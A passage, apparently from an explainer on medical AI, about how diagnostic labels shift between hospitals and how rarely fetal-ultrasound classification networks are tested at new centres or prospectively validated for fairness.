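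The labels can change as well. Koh and colleagues note that the relation between a patient's data and the diagnosis may shift when clinicians change their procedures or the definition of a disease. The same X-ray could then have a different correct label at the new hospital. Developers could use example weights to correct for this only if they knew how the labelling differed, and they would normally need labelled images from that hospital to find out.

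Developers often lack such images or do not use them. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of networks that identify standard views in pregnancy scans. Only 27 tested their network at a centre that had not supplied training data, and accuracy there fell by a median of 6.4 points. None prospectively validated a method for reducing unfairness, which requires testing it on patients who arrived after the method was fixed.
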